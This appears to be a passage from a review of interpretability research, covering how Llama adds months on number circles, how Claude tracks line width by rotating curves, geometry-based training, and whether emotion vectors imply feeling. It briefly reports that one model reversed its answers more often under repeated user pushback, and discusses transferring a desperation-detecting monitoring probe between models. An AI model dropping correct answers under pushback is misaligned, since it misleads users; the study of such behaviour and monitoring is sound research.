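There are at least two ways to work out six months after August. On a circle of months, each month takes up 30 degrees, so August is at 240 degrees and six months is another 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. Another way is to add 8 and 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds the numbers. The model combines the month and the number in layer 18, at the last token of the question. The researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer month at that token until layers 22 to 25, but they found a circle at the token naming the starting month in every part of the network they examined.

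The best evidence comes from copying part of the model's activation from one kind of question into another. The researchers located the part that carries the result. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum in the month question, so the model had not yet converted that sum to a month of the year.

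Some wrong answers also fit this account. Llama often fails on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. The researchers took month questions it got wrong and copied its intermediate result into an addition problem. The correct sum, which is 30 in the October example, appeared in 63 percent of these interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

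Llama does use circles for this addition, but the circles represent numbers, with periods that include 2, 5, 10 and 20. For example, 14 is four-tenths of the way around the circle of period 10 and four-fifths of the way around the circle of period 5, and its position on the circle of period 2 shows that it is even. The same circles appear in problems about months, weekdays and hours, and in plain sums.

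The model relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, for plain addition. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they switched off all the layer's other neurons instead, it fell only to 86 percent. They could also change the answer by moving the sum to a new position on the number circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They take this as a sign that these positions alone may not fully control the later steps.

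The result is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the day or month itself, mostly before any addition took place. The later layers may use the circle only to identify the month as August, and may then treat August as 8. In that case, the model does not use the fact that September lies next to August when it adds. The finding covers one model and only forward addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as how many months separate July from September, which a model might answer by a different method.

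### Comparing two curves to break a line

Line breaks are a case where a model seems to use the angles themselves. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance in its average activations for counts from 1 to 150. It represents the width of the previous lines on a similar curve. An attention head then rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each width lines up with a count slightly below it.

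A simplified version shows why this is useful. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and width k at 2k degrees, then rotate the widths back by 10 degrees. The dot product of the two positions, if both have length 1, is

cos(2(k − i) − 10)

with the angle in degrees. It reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. If the model stored each number only as a distance along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product grows steadily with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line.

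Claude uses several such heads, each with a different offset. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads distinguishes them. Later in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91.

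Interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from one early layer, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where a line break came next. In a passage with a 42-character line, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions.

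These interventions show that the curve carries the count. A separate analysis of the attention heads' weights shows that the model compares two curves by rotating them. Together, these findings are stronger evidence that a model uses an arrangement than any of the steering results on emotions, because the heads' response depends on the relation between two positions.

### Training a model to have a tidier shape

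If a model uses an arrangement, making the arrangement more regular might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They trained the model to place the starting month and the number of months to add more exactly on the number circles, without rewarding correct answers. They did the same with a spiral-shaped curve for character counts.

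| Version of the model | Month questions correct | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Trained only on the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original, with the tidier positions copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

On the month questions, training on the shape alone worked about as well as ordinary training, and on line breaks it achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The original model scored low on the month questions partly because they included much larger numbers than those Feucht and colleagues used.

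The last row suggests that the tidier positions were not themselves responsible for the improvement. For months, copying them into the original model did no better than copying in a random set of dimensions, while copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something beyond the shape it targeted.

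On the month problems, part of the reason may be that Llama often gets the right sum but then fails to convert it into a month. More exact number circles would not fix that step. The experiment shows that a known shape can guide training, but it gives much less evidence that an irregular shape caused the original errors.

### Two models with one map and different behaviour

Jeong compared how emotions are arranged in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B with how the models behave. These are the two models that responded so differently to repeated pushback. They also differed, in the opposite direction, in following instructions about form, such as answering in exactly three sentences. On tasks each model could do, Qwen averaged 0.61 for following the instruction and Llama averaged 0.85. All of this involved neutral content and did not test whether the models refuse harmful requests.

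The two models' emotion patterns have a correlation of 0.81, slightly below the average of 0.83 for the ten pairs of established tuned models. Jeong mistakenly describes it as slightly above average, but it is close to the average in either case. Jeong concludes that the difference in the models' behaviour arises in later processing that draws on a shared arrangement.

The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single pair. If the ten pushback scenarios are independent, a gap as large as eight reversals to two would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The probability is somewhat higher because Jeong picked the pair for its contrast.

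A table of angles also doesn't record how strongly each emotion vector responds when a user objects. Qwen and Llama could arrange emotions the same way but activate them to different degrees during an argument. Jeong did not measure the vectors during the pushback, so the difference in behaviour might still involve emotion concepts.

Suppose a company monitors one model with a probe that detects desperation and wants to use the probe on another model. It can't copy the probe directly because the models' axes differ, but a similar arrangement of concepts makes it more feasible to fit a map between the models and translate the probe. In the single-language models, a translated activation shifted the answer about a capital city, which suggests that such maps can preserve usable information.

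A translated probe may identify the same concept, but a level of activation that precedes a bad decision in one model might be harmless in another. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, the two Qwen3 models needed steering about seven times as strong as Llama's for comparable changes in behaviour. The company would therefore have to set new alarm thresholds by observing the new model's behaviour.

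### Use does not reveal origin

An arrangement that comes from word statistics can still be useful to a model. GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, has circles for days and months much like Mistral's. But Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Word statistics can explain why both models have the circles, but only Mistral was shown to use them for these questions. A larger model may learn to use a structure that was already there.

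The curve for character counts has a different origin. Claude's attention heads compute the number of characters since the last line break from the lengths of the tokens, and they presumably learned to do this because the count helps predict line breaks. The count is not a word, so it does not appear in any table of word pairs.

The success of steering with emotions is therefore no evidence against the view that their arrangement comes from text, and the steering effects would be real even if it does. Whether a model uses the distances between emotions remains untested. A researcher could, for example, give a model a passage about two people, ask which of them is in the better mood, and look for a step that compares the two emotions. If attention heads align the two people's positions along the valence axis, much as they align counts with line widths, that would be evidence that the model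 uses the distances, which steering can't show.

### Why none of this shows that a model feels anything

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and are produced partly by internal emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. Their experiments connect an activation to an output. The line-break experiments do too, since changing Claude's internal character count changes what it writes, and this effect does not imply that Claude feels anything either.

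The emotion vectors also aren't specific to Claude. They were derived from stories about invented characters, and they respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it is a user's, a character's or the assistant's. A high reading on the "afraid" vector may mean only that the text is about someone who is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that encodes an emotional state for the assistant, although the model could track one by attending to earlier tokens.

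The preference scores have the same limitation, because they record which of two replies the model rates as more likely. A model that had learned how people talk about pleasant and unpleasant activities could produce such scores whether or not it experienced anything. The experiments don't rule out experience either, since they test only how the vectors affect output.
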